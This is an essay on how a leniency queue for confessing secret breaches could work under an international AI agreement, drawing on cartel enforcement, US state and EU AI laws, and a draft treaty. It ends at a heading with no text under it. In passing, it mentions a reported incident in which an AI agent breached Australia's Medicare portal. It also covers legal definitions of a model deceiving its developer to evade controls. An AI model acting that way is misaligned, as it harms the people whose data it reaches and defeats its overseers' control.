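# Designing a confession queue shared by an international AI body and national regulators

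## What a confession queue is and who would use one for AI

A confession queue is a procedure for uncovering secret violations. An authority promises its best treatment to the first participant who reports, and less or nothing to those who report later. Competition authorities developed the procedure against cartels, which are secret agreements between rival firms to fix prices or divide markets. They offer *leniency*, which is full or partial relief from punishment, to participants who confess and cooperate. Full relief, or immunity, normally goes only to the first firm. A firm rarely has its evidence ready on the day it discovers the problem, so most authorities also grant a *marker*, a dated reservation of a place in the queue. Of the 56 jurisdictions in *Use of Markers in Leniency Programmes* (2014), a background paper from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy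 countries, 53 had a leniency programme and 43 had markers.

An international agreement to limit advanced AI would face a similar difficulty, because violators would hide what they did and hold the best evidence of it. Anyone designing a queue for such an agreement has to decide whether a marker from the agreement's own body should bind national authorities, and how that body's queue should rank against theirs if different participants come first in different places. They also have to decide what should happen when the national regulator belongs to the state directing the breach. There are national AI laws and draft agreements, but there is no international AI body with a leniency queue. The mechanism is easiest to understand in cartel enforcement, where it already operates.

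### Why the first confession earns immunity

Suppose two firms, A and B, secretly agree to raise their prices. While both keep quiet, both profit, and an outside investigator has little evidence. The authority then promises that whichever firm confesses first will pay no fine, while the other will pay in full. If A stays silent today and B confesses tomorrow, A loses the only place in the queue that carries immunity, and A knows that B can reason the same way. A change of management at B might be enough to prompt a confession.

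The OECD's *Challenges and Co-Ordination of Leniency Programmes* (2018) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, though the fit is loose. In the textbook version, each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, but a cartel member that trusts its partner and sees little danger from investigators does better by staying silent, because confession ends the profits and may bring lawsuits from customers. The promise of immunity therefore works only if members have some fear of being caught. The same paper lists three preconditions: a high risk of detection even without a confession, sanctions that outweigh the gains, and rules clear enough for an applicant to predict how it will be treated. If an AI body had no means of its own to find hidden computing, nobody would believe the threat of detection, and its offer of immunity would give them little reason to confess.

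The history of the American and European programmes suggests how much the third condition matters. The US Department of Justice began offering leniency in 1978 and received about one application a year. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first applicant to come forward before an investigation began, kept immunity available after that point, and protected cooperating officers from prosecution. Applications rose to more than one a month. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, started in 1996 with a vaguer offer of a 75 to 100% reduction for the first firm and up to 50% for later ones. Firms tended to wait until an investigation was under way, because the reward for coming first was uncertain and the reward for coming second was not much worse. Both programmes changed several rules at once, so the effect of certainty can't be separated from that of generosity. Today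 the Commission gives the first firm full immunity, the second a reduction of 30 to 50%, the third 20 to 30%, and any others up to 20%, according to its public guide, *Leniency*.

An applicant's *rank*, its place in the queue, decides whether it gets immunity, a reduced penalty or nothing. A firm can't easily take a confession back. If firm A hands over its evidence and then learns that firm B came first, A has helped build the case against itself, so a firm that can't tell what its rank will be has a good reason to wait.

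In a real case close to the two-firm example, Virgin Atlantic applied to Britain's Office of Fair Trading for immunity over alleged collusion with British Airways on fuel surcharges. Virgin employees who admitted involvement received immunity from prosecution, while four former British Airways employees faced criminal charges from August 2008. The trial collapsed in 2010 after the discovery of a large volume of Virgin's electronic material that neither the prosecuting authority nor the defendants had been able to review. According to the OECD, critics objected that little except speed separated the defendants from the witnesses. That is a fair complaint about justice, but the incentive is meant to reward speed. The collapse also shows why an authority has to insist on the full evidence behind a quick confession.

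It is harder to say whether leniency prevents cartels as well as exposing them. The OECD's 2018 paper cites 2007 work by Miller, which found that American cartel discoveries rose after the 1993 reform and then fell sharply, as one would expect if fewer cartels were forming. But nobody can count undetected cartels, and a review by Marvão and Spagnolo, cited in the OECD's 2014 paper, found no strong evidence in either direction.

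### How a marker works

The procedure starts with a call, usually from the firm's lawyer. Under the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Leniency* (2022), the lawyer can ask whether immunity is still available for a particular product without naming the client. The lawyer must first commit the client to apply immediately if the answer is yes, which discourages lawyers from asking just to find out whether there is an investigation.

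The firm then supplies just enough information for the authority to check whether somebody has already reported the same cartel. If the place is free, the authority records the date and time and sets a deadline. In the United States, no other applicant can obtain a marker for the same conspiracy in the meantime, under *7-3.000*, the chapter on criminal antitrust enforcement in the Department of Justice's Justice Manual. The marker can also determine which rules apply. In its *Leniency Policy* (2025), the department promises to judge each application under the version in force when the applicant received its marker.

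The firm must *perfect* the marker by supplying the full evidence before the deadline. The Commission then treats the application as if the firm had filed it on the day of the marker. A firm that misses the Commission's deadline may still apply, but its application is no longer backdated, so a rival that filed in the interval would be ahead of it. In the United States, a firm that perfects its marker then receives a conditional leniency letter, and the final letter normally follows only after any prosecutions have ended. Scott Hammond, then a senior Justice Department official, estimated in 2012 that a third of American applicants never perfected their markers, mostly because a closer look turned up no violation.

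An applicant can still lose its place after perfection. Applicants to the European Commission must keep cooperating and must not destroy evidence or tip off the other cartel members. The Commission reports withdrawing conditional immunity only once, from Deltafina, which told the other members of an Italian tobacco cartel about its application before the inspections. When an applicant loses its place this way, nobody behind it moves up. This rule removes any reward for getting the firm in front disqualified, but it leaves the first place empty.

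The authorities running the two largest leniency programmes differed in how much information they asked for at the start and how long they waited for the rest, according to *Use of Markers in Leniency Programs* (2014) by the Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC), which represents companies at the OECD.

| | United States | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives a marker | Any applicant who meets the conditions | An applicant whose request the Commission decides, case by case, to accept |
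| Information at the start | Some evidence of a criminal violation, its general nature, the industry or product, and the client's identity | Name and address, the other participants, products, territories, duration, type of conduct, applications elsewhere, and a reason for needing a marker |
| First deadline | Typically three months, with extensions more the rule than the exception | No more than a few weeks |

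The American figure is somewhat uncertain. The OECD's 2014 paper for the same meeting gives the usual US period as 30 days. The figures may differ because the OECD paper drew on published guidance and commercial guides, while BIAC described what its members encountered in practice.

The Commission set stricter terms because it worried that firms would race to hold a place instead of racing to deliver evidence, and that news of the application would leak during a long wait. BIAC answered that the lower American threshold had not visibly harmed enforcement. It also warned that hurried applicants make broad claims they can't support, and said they need time because processing email files alone can take weeks and employees who fear prison seldom talk freely at a first interview. BIAC represents the companies that file these applications, so one would expect it to prefer easy terms. The Commission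 has still moved some way towards BIAC's position. By 2022 it was routinely granting markers to applicants who met the conditions, generally for one month and sometimes longer in international cases.

American practice has become stricter in two respects. In 2014 a lawyer could, in limited circumstances, hold a place for two or three days without naming the client. The Department of Justice's revised guidance appears to have ended that option, according to a commentary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. The department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy and Issues Revised Plain Language Answers* also announced that companies must now report promptly after discovering the violation.

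### Secret breaches of an AI agreement

A group of states might agree to cap the size of training runs (the long computations in which an AI model learns from data) and to register the specialised chips they require. A hypothetical *international AI body* would verify compliance. A developer could break the agreement by training a large model at an undeclared site, or by declaring a run truthfully except for the amount of computing it used. A company could also keep several thousand chips off the register.

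A cartel has at least two members by definition, but a single developer could commit one of these breaches by carrying out a secret training run. A developer acting alone would have no accomplice who might confess first. In practice, it would often need suppliers to sell it chips, a firm to run the data centre and engineers to set up the computation. Those people and firms would feel pressure to confess only if the agreement made them liable too. Otherwise, the developer would be the queue's only possible applicant. EU competition law already allows significant fines for a company that was never active in the cartel's market but actively helped the cartel, and the European Commission accepts leniency applications from such facilitators.

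### Companies, individuals and states

The most familiar kind of confessor in cartel programmes is a company. It wants immunity from fines and, where the law provides for them, criminal charges. It also wants protection for its staff, because it can't assemble the evidence without them. In the US, if a company reports before the authorities have begun an investigation or heard of the violation from anyone else, and meets the other conditions, its current directors, officers and employees who cooperate also avoid criminal charges. If it reports later, the Department of Justice decides whether to protect them.

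An individual who took part in wrongdoing may want to confess without the company. American policy grants leniency to a person who reports before an investigation has begun, provided that the authorities have no other source and that the person is candid, cooperates fully, and neither coerced others nor clearly led the scheme. *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, a legal commentary, describes the friction this creates between a company and its culpable employees as intentional. For AI, the race to confess between a company and its employees could matter more than the race between companies, because an engineer who helped disguise a training run can report the developer even when no other company was involved.

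Neither programme offers a model for states. American leniency covers organisations and individuals, and the Commission's covers companies. But a government might have reasons to come forward. A new administration could discover a project that its predecessor had hidden, much as new managers sometimes find that their firm belongs to a cartel, which is the EU's example of a good reason to ask for a marker. Such a government would want relief from whatever penalties the agreement imposes on its parties. Its confession would also expose the companies and officials who had acted on its orders, and relief for the state would not cover them unless the rules provided for it.

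A whistleblower who took no part in the breach has no punishment to escape and so doesn't need a place in the queue. Whistleblowers need protection from retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion, and often anonymity. EU law provides the protection, and the Commission runs an online tool that lets informants write to it anonymously. Whether someone is a whistleblower or a confessor can depend on the authority they report to. The Commission doesn't fine individuals, but a number of EU countries punish them for joining a cartel, so an employee who took part may face no penalty from the Commission but still risk serious punishment at home.

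Whistleblowers still affect the queue from outside, because an employee's report may close off immunity while the company hesitates. The United States now pays whistleblowers between 15% and 30% of criminal fines of at least $1 million, under a programme that began in July 2025 with a focus on postal operations and federal procurement, according to Bloomberg Government's *How to Know When to Use DOJ’s Antitrust Whistleblower Program* (2025). The law firm King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division’s New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) argues that the money encourages employees to report before their company has finished its own inquiry or made a decision about leniency. An AI body that wanted lone developers to confess could create similar pressure by rewarding employees who report them.

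### One breach, several authorities

A single secret training run could break several countries' laws at once. Suppose a developer has its headquarters in one country, a data centre in a second and chips exported from a third. The regulator in the first country might impose penalties for the unauthorised run, the one in the second for the undeclared site, and the one in the third for the diversion of the chips. The international body might add its own for a false declaration. Each would act under its own rules, so a promise of leniency from one would not stop the others from imposing penalties.

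Cartel members already have to seek immunity separately from each competition authority, and even inside the EU a filing with the Commission doesn't count as a filing with a national authority. Two members of the same cartel can therefore each come first in a different country. BIAC points out that each may then have to deny or play down in one country what it has openly confessed in another, so neither cooperates fully. The OECD adds that a firm may decide to report nowhere if one important jurisdiction leaves its place in the queue in doubt, though it concedes that this analysis of incentives is largely speculative.

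An international AI body could reduce the doubt with either of two kinds of marker. With a *date-carrying marker*, other authorities would have to accept the marker's date, but each would still decide whether to grant leniency. With a *binding marker*, they would also have to grant the promised relief once the marker was perfected. Both kinds depend on national authorities honouring them. This is hard to expect in a *state-directed breach*, which is one that a government party to the agreement has ordered, funded or knowingly protected. The regulator that has to honour the marker then answers to the government accused in the confession.

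## What AI laws and draft AI agreements provide now

Some of the authorities that would have to honour an international marker already exist. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report dangerous incidents, and each law empowers an authority to seek penalties. An international agreement is still hypothetical, but researchers have drafted versions detailed enough to trace how a confession would be handled.

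### The authorities that would share the queue

The three American laws apply to frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetical steps, the usual measure of computing effort). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event count:

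- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or theft of or tampering with them, if it leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model, if it leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident
- deception by a model that gets around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

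New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions but allow only 72 hours. The final text of New York's RAISE Act is in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* dates its signing to 6 July 2026. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 California's is the only one of the three in force. All three states require incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to be reported to a suitable authority within 24 hours.

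The EU AI Act (2024) has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if more than 10²⁵ operations were used to train it. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
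| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

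The American laws mainly address accidents and don't cap training. A developer that secretly trained a very large model and hurt nobody would have no incident to report. The draft agreement discussed below would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American threshold, so a run at 10²⁵ could break the agreement even if none of the three state laws covered the developer. The EU AI Act comes closer to what an international agreement would need, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. Concealing a run can therefore be a violation in itself if the Act covers the model.

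The penalties also apply to very few parties. Every frontier developer in the three states must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a civil penalty for failing to report. Chip suppliers, data-centre operators and individual engineers face no penalty under these provisions. They would have no penalty to avoid by confessing, so a large developer would be the only party in the queue.

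### What a developer gains by reporting itself

In the three American states, a developer that reports on time avoids only the penalty for failing to report. The penalty for any other violation depends on severity, and none of the laws lists voluntary disclosure or cooperation as grounds for reducing it. An Attorney General might treat a developer that came forward more leniently, but the developer can't count on this, just as cartel members couldn't count on their reward under the European Commission's early leniency programme.

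Reporting an incident can even leave a developer worse off. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and failing to follow it is itself a violation, so an honest incident report may contain the evidence for a second penalty. In Illinois the report goes straight to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over a violation. In New York the office that receives reports must consider passing them to the Attorney General. All three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists and customers, but enforcement officials can still see them.

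The EU AI Act gives some credit for self-reporting. When national authorities set fines under Article 99, they must consider whether the operator notified them of the infringement, how far it cooperated, and whether another authority has already fined it for the same infringement. But the Act sets no fixed discount and doesn't rank companies by who reported first, so a company that reports second may do as well as the first. Article 101, which governs the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models, doesn't list self-reporting as a factor. The companies most likely to break a limit on training are therefore not covered by Article 99, the provision that rewards disclosure most clearly.

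The state laws have one feature that resembles a marker. A first report needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and a short description (California and New York also ask whether it involved internal use of the model), and the developer may amend the report when it learns more. Unlike a marker, however, an early report doesn't put the developer ahead of others, and its date proves only that the developer met its deadline.

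### Whether one report counts elsewhere

A developer active in all three states would normally have to report the same incident in each of them, because each law's duties apply in addition to those under other laws. The exception concerns federal rules. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as compliant with the state's reporting rules for as long as it does. The federal standard need not require any report to California, but a developer that breaks it after making the declaration also violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

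New York has a similar provision, but the developer must send the state a copy of any federal incident report when it files the report federally. Illinois requires its agency to designate qualifying federal rules, while California and New York only permit it. Unlike the other two states, Illinois accepts only federal rules that require independent audits equivalent to its own.

These provisions come closer than anything else in the three laws to making a filing with one authority count with another, but they fall well short of a binding marker. They determine whether a developer has met its duty to report but not how it is treated if it reports a violation, so a federal promise of leniency would not oblige California's Attorney General to grant any. They also don't cover reports made in another state, in another country or to an international body.

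The method could still provide a workable basis for a date-carrying marker. A national regulator could examine the international AI body's filing rules in advance, agree to accept the dates of filings made under them, and keep the power to withdraw if the rules got worse. New York's requirement of a simultaneous copy would be harder to adopt, because if a state had directed the breach, the copy would give the confession to the government being accused.

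American law already makes some allowance for government projects. All three states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a federal contract called for a secret training run, the developer might not have to report it to California.

### The Medicare breach

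In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

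SB 53, the reporting law in OpenAI's home state of California, may not have applied to the incident. Under the law, autonomous hacking by a model is a catastrophic risk only if it threatens mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and a breach with minor effects falls far below that threshold. The incident might have qualified if the agent had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls, but only if the deception had also increased catastrophic risk.

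A report to California would not necessarily have reached Australia either. California may forward incident reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That list includes no foreign governments, and Illinois's list is nearly identical. New York's office will be able to inform "other governmental entities", which might cover foreign ones.

The same agent could thus expose its developer to Australian law on privacy and computer intrusion, and to American law on AI safety or false statements about risk. A company that wanted to come forward quickly would have had to approach each government separately, though the legal exposure doesn't show that OpenAI delayed to protect itself.

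### Following a confession through a draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the institute, contains a full draft agreement. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility.

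Two bodies in the proposed coalition matter for a confession. The Coalition Technical Body gathers information and proposes rules, which makes it the closest equivalent to an international AI body. It sits below an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

Suppose the US government secretly orders a prohibited training run, and an American engineer who worked on it reports it to the technical body. The engineer can use a confidential channel and may remain anonymous. Under Article X, however, the technical body must give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives, unfiltered, so the accused government would routinely receive the confession. The same would apply to a Chinese engineer reporting a Chinese project.

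The same article requires the technical body to protect informants' identities and disclose them "only when strictly necessary". This conflicts with the duty to share, and the draft doesn't specify which rule prevails. One could argue that a name isn't relevant to compliance and so falls outside the duty to share, but that argument is weak because the duty covers everything the body receives. An exception for confessions would resolve the conflict, but it would let the body hold evidence that one or both governments couldn't see.

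Withholding an informant's name might not be enough to protect them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds. They offer these figures to show that governments could keep track of researchers, but such small numbers also put informants at risk, because a detailed account of a secret project could have come from only a few people. Anonymity would also conflict with leniency, because an authority can't promise relief to somebody it can't identify.

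The next obstacle is getting an inspection. China could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, and the United States could refuse. If the United States consented, it would have 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search departing people and vehicles. Both China and the United States would have to approve the inspectors.

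China could also raise a formal concern under Article XI. It would have to notify the United States, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to clarify. If the explanation didn't satisfy China, the Council could decide whether there had been a violation and what to do about it. That decision, too, appears to need consensus. Under the draft, concerns about retaliation and leaked identities go through the same procedure, so a government that exposed and punished the engineer could probably block a ruling on that.

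Scher and colleagues have a serious argument for the sharing rule. They assume that neither government trusts the other, and they think each will insist on checking compliance with its own analysts. If the technical body could withhold information, each side would wonder what it was missing. Full sharing also means that the United States can't suppress the engineer's report, because China has it too. China could respond with sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would allow it to sabotage or attack the facility, subject to the Council's later review. The confession could therefore lead to action, but it would also tell the American government that somebody had talked, and it would leave China to choose between doing little and escalating.

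The procedure works better when the accused state has no seat on the Council. That state would not automatically receive the report and would have no vote on the inspection. It would be safe from inspection only if the United States or China protected it. The procedure is therefore weakest for the two countries where most frontier development takes place.

An engineer who understood these rules might avoid the technical body. The draft also protects people who report to a party to the agreement, and the duty to share everything applies only to the technical body. An American or Chinese engineer could therefore report directly to the other country's government. This would carry less risk of exposure than reporting to the technical body, though the engineer's own government would probably regard them as a spy.

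The draft would give researchers another opportunity to speak, in interviews that American and Chinese officials conduct to check compliance with limits on research. The researcher's home state may oversee the interview. The stated purpose of this oversight is to prevent misconduct by the interviewers, but it would also discourage researchers from confessing to a project their government had ordered.

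### A version with majority voting

The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its Executive Council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Each member has one vote, and a majority can approve a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could stop one alone. An accused member would need enough allies to deny its opponents a majority, which is possible but harder than using a veto.

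The website's version of *Article X* has the same restriction on disclosing identities and ban on retaliation. But it lacks the clause that gives the United States and China everything the agency receives, so nothing overrides the protection of the informant's name. In this version, the agency's own officials would carry out the inspection, though the inspected state must still approve the team.

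Still, the accused government might learn the site's location and the nature of the evidence even if the engineer's name stayed secret. The Council considers the available information before it votes, and both the United States and China hold permanent seats. The website's draft doesn't require an accused member to leave the room or abstain.

Majority voting is plainly better for a confession, but an agreement needs members before it can inspect anyone. Either government might refuse to join an agreement under which other states could vote inspectors into its military facilities. Scher and colleagues justify their smaller Council by pointing to where power over AI lies, and argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments must agree to changes.

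### Whether protection from retaliation amounts to immunity

Both drafts forbid retaliation against informants and list "civil or criminal actions" as a form of retaliation. They protect employees, contractors, public officials and suppliers, and neither excludes people who took part in the breach. On a generous reading, the drafts therefore already give immunity to a participant who confesses. Scher and colleagues expect some informants to come from inside secret projects.

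A narrower reading is more convincing. Retaliation normally means punishing people because they reported something. Prosecuting the engineer for helping with an illegal training run would be a response to the run, at least if prosecutors would also have charged a colleague who stayed silent. The MIRI draft also requires governments to punish prohibited research severely enough to deter it, and it makes no exception for researchers who report themselves. A court trying to reconcile these duties would probably forbid charges brought in revenge for a report but allow charges for the original offence.

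Ordinary whistleblower law draws a similar line. Under SB 53, an employee must first show that a protected report contributed to an action against them. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This protects the employee's job but doesn't affect the employee's own liability. The new protection covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, though other workers keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law.

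Even the generous reading would not create a queue, though it would make confession safer. The tenth engineer to come forward would receive the same protection as the first, as would one who waited until inspectors arrived, so nobody would have a reason to confess before a colleague did. An informant would have to act in good faith and provide credible information, but would not have to stop taking part in the scheme, hand over documents or keep cooperating. The person who designed the scheme could also qualify, whereas American antitrust policy refuses individual leniency to anyone who clearly led the wrongdoing.

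### Asylum and the value of insiders

The drafts would require governments that join to offer informants and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, issue them travel documents and help them leave safely. For an engineer accusing their own government, this could matter more than a promise of immunity, which would depend on the courts of the country they had accused.

Scher and colleagues cite two American laws as precedents. A 1949 law allowed the admission of up to a hundred defectors a year, along with their immediate families, for reasons of national security or intelligence. A 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology. Both laws let the United States choose people it wanted. Promising protection to any qualifying informant, including one who embarrasses an ally, is a larger step, and Scher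 and colleagues acknowledge that refugee law might need amending before AI whistleblowing clearly qualified. They also raise the possibility of paying informants, but warn that this could look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

They see a gap in nuclear verification that their draft is meant to fill. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, can receive information from insiders, but neither its safeguards nor the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant whose government retaliates. Informants could be at least as important for AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways of checking compliance, three of which rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The others use security features in chips or monitoring devices attached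 to them, and much of that technology still needs to be built or thoroughly tested. Until it works, an agreement would depend heavily on what insiders were willing to report.

Asylum is a limited substitute for leniency because it can protect an engineer who leaves the country but not a company, which can't move its data centres, staff and customers beyond the reach of the government it has accused.

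### Companies and governments that want to confess

The MIRI draft protects individuals and offers companies almost nothing. Its list of people covered includes suppliers and contractors, but the clause introduces everyone on the list as individuals, so it is hard to read those words as including firms. A developer that discovered an illegal run by one of its own teams would have no assurance about what would happen if it reported the run.

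The technical body could not simply add a leniency programme like those that competition authorities run, because it has no penalties of its own to waive. The Council can require more monitoring, demand the surrender of AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, but it directs these measures at states. Punishing companies is left to national law, so any relief the body promised a company would be from penalties that the body does not impose.

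Under Article IV, a government that discovers a training run above the limits, even through its own checks, must report and halt it. Nothing reduces the consequences for a government that complies. The Council could choose to be lenient, but a new administration considering whether to expose its predecessor's project couldn't know that beforehand. The United States and China would have less to fear, since each could apparently block measures against itself. A smaller state would have to hope that both favored leniency.

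Neither draft provides for a marker, which would reserve an informant's place. An informant can submit a report, but neither draft sets a deadline for the remaining evidence. Neither draft ranks informants, so the order in which they report has no effect. If markers and ranking were added to the MIRI draft, an accused government could cancel the marker given to its own engineer, because each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

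### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments are not close to adopting anything like these drafts. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. The following month, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel's job is to assess evidence, and it cannot inspect facilities or impose penalties.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans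 must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

An incident channel between governments could be useful after an accident, when the government sending the message wants the other side to know what happened. It would be little help to an engineer or company reporting a state-directed breach, because the report would have to pass through the government that ordered the breach.

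## The European Union: separate queues at two levels

In the European Union, the European Commission and a national competition authority can both punish the same cartel. Regulation 1/2003, which has applied since May 2004, gives them parallel powers to enforce Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's ban on cartels. The Commission usually handles cartels that affect more than three member states, but a national authority may act against one that affects its own territory.

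The European Commission and national competition authorities coordinate through the European Competition Network, but each keeps its own leniency queue. A firm that confesses to the Commission can also submit a *summary application*, a short filing that holds its place in a national authority's queue while the Commission handles the full application. A firm can still have different places in the two queues, as the freight company DHL did when it was first in the Commission's queue but not in Italy's. An international AI body and national AI regulators could coordinate separate queues in much the same way.

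### DHL's two applications

In June 2007 DHL told the Commission about several infringements in international freight forwarding, the business of arranging transport for other companies' goods. Five weeks later DHL filed a summary application with the Italian competition authority. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 20 January 2016* (2016) gives the dates of these and later filings.

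| Date | Filed with the Commission | Filed with the Italian authority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2007 | DHL, on international freight forwarding | |
| 12 July 2007 | | DHL, on freight forwarding (scope disputed) |
| 19 November 2007 | Deutsche Bahn, for itself and Schenker, on road freight | |
| 12 December 2007 | | Schenker, on road freight |
| 20 December 2007 | DHL, with information on road freight in Italy | |
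| 12 May 2008 | | Agility, on road freight |
| 23 June 2008 | | DHL, expressly adding road freight |

The Commission granted DHL conditional immunity for air, sea and road freight on 24 September 2007, well before Schenker applied anywhere. But in June 2008 the Commission decided to pursue only air freight and left the national authorities free to pursue the rest. DHL's immunity from the Commission did not protect it from an Italian fine for road freight, so its protection there depended on its place in the Italian queue.

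DHL said that its July application covered the whole sector, and that it had given no examples from road freight only because it had not yet found any. The Italian authority read the application as covering only sea and air freight, and dated DHL's road freight application to 23 June 2008, more than six months after Schenker's.

In June 2011 the authority found that all three companies had taken part in a road freight cartel. Schenker paid no fine because it was the first applicant, the only place in the queue that made a large difference. According to the judgment, DHL's fine was reduced to 49% of the initial amount and Agility's to 50%. DHL therefore received a slightly larger reduction than Agility, even though the authority's dates put it third in the queue, six weeks behind Agility.

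### Why the Court found no link

DHL asked the Italian courts to annul the part of the decision that denied it first place. It lost in the regional court and appealed to the Council of State, which referred three questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. The Court ruled against DHL on all three.

The first concerned the network's Model Leniency Programme, a 2006 template for national rules. DHL argued that it bound the Italian authority, since national authorities had formally undertaken to respect the network's principles. The Court of Justice held that the network exists for discussion and cooperation and has no power to make binding rules, whatever its members have promised. If AI regulators only issued a joint statement promising to honour an international body's markers, a court could dismiss it in the same way.

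DHL also argued that the Italian authority should have read its summary application in light of the fuller one it filed with the Commission. The Court found no legal link between the two applications, even where a summary matches the Commission filing exactly. The EU had no single system for receiving confessions, so each member state ran its programme under its own law. The Court reasoned that if the programmes were independent, the applications made under them had to be too. A duty to interpret the national application through the one filed with the Commission would have made the national application secondary, which the decentralised system did not allow.

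The Court also refused to require the Italian authority to ask DHL or the Commission about the apparent gap, because it thought such a duty would weaken the applicant's obligation to cooperate. A firm must make the scope of its filing clear and tell the national authority if the cartel turns out to be larger than it first reported.

This reasoning explains the law as it stood, but it is a weak argument for designing separate queues. The applications were independent because legislators had never linked the programmes, and nothing in the judgment suggests that they could not have. The founders of an AI agreement would be free to choose either a shared queue or separate ones.

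Finally, DHL argued that Schenker should not have been able to file a summary application for immunity in Italy, because it was not first at the Commission. The Court disagreed, accepting that a firm that could get only a reduced fine from the Commission might be the first to inform a national authority, and could then receive full immunity there if the Commission did not pursue the same matter. In the Court's view, leniency is meant to encourage applications and create uncertainty inside cartels.

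Uncertainty helps an authority when cartel members don't know whether a partner will confess, but DHL had already confessed and didn't know how an authority would treat its confession. EU legislators later acknowledged this problem in the preamble to their 2019 reform, warning that differences between national programmes leave firms unsure of their immunity and might weaken their incentive to apply (Official Journal of the European Union, 2019). This effect on incentives is hard to confirm because firms that decide not to confess rarely disclose that decision.

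### Separate queues and a disputed scope

DHL lost because the queues were separate and the two sides disagreed about what its July filing covered. Either problem alone would probably have been harmless. If the July application had clearly named road freight, DHL would have been five months ahead of Schenker in Italy, even with separate queues. If Italy had been obliged to follow the Commission's understanding of the case, the vague wording would have mattered much less, because the Commission had granted DHL conditional immunity covering road freight by September.

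Even if the queues were joined, a shared date would therefore be of little use until the authorities agreed on a rule for what it covers. Suppose a developer reports a secret training run at one data centre and discovers four months later that the same team also used a second. One regulator might treat the second site as part of the original breach and keep the first date, while another might treat it as a new breach and put the developer behind a chip supplier that had reported the site in the meantime.

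### Summary applications since 2019

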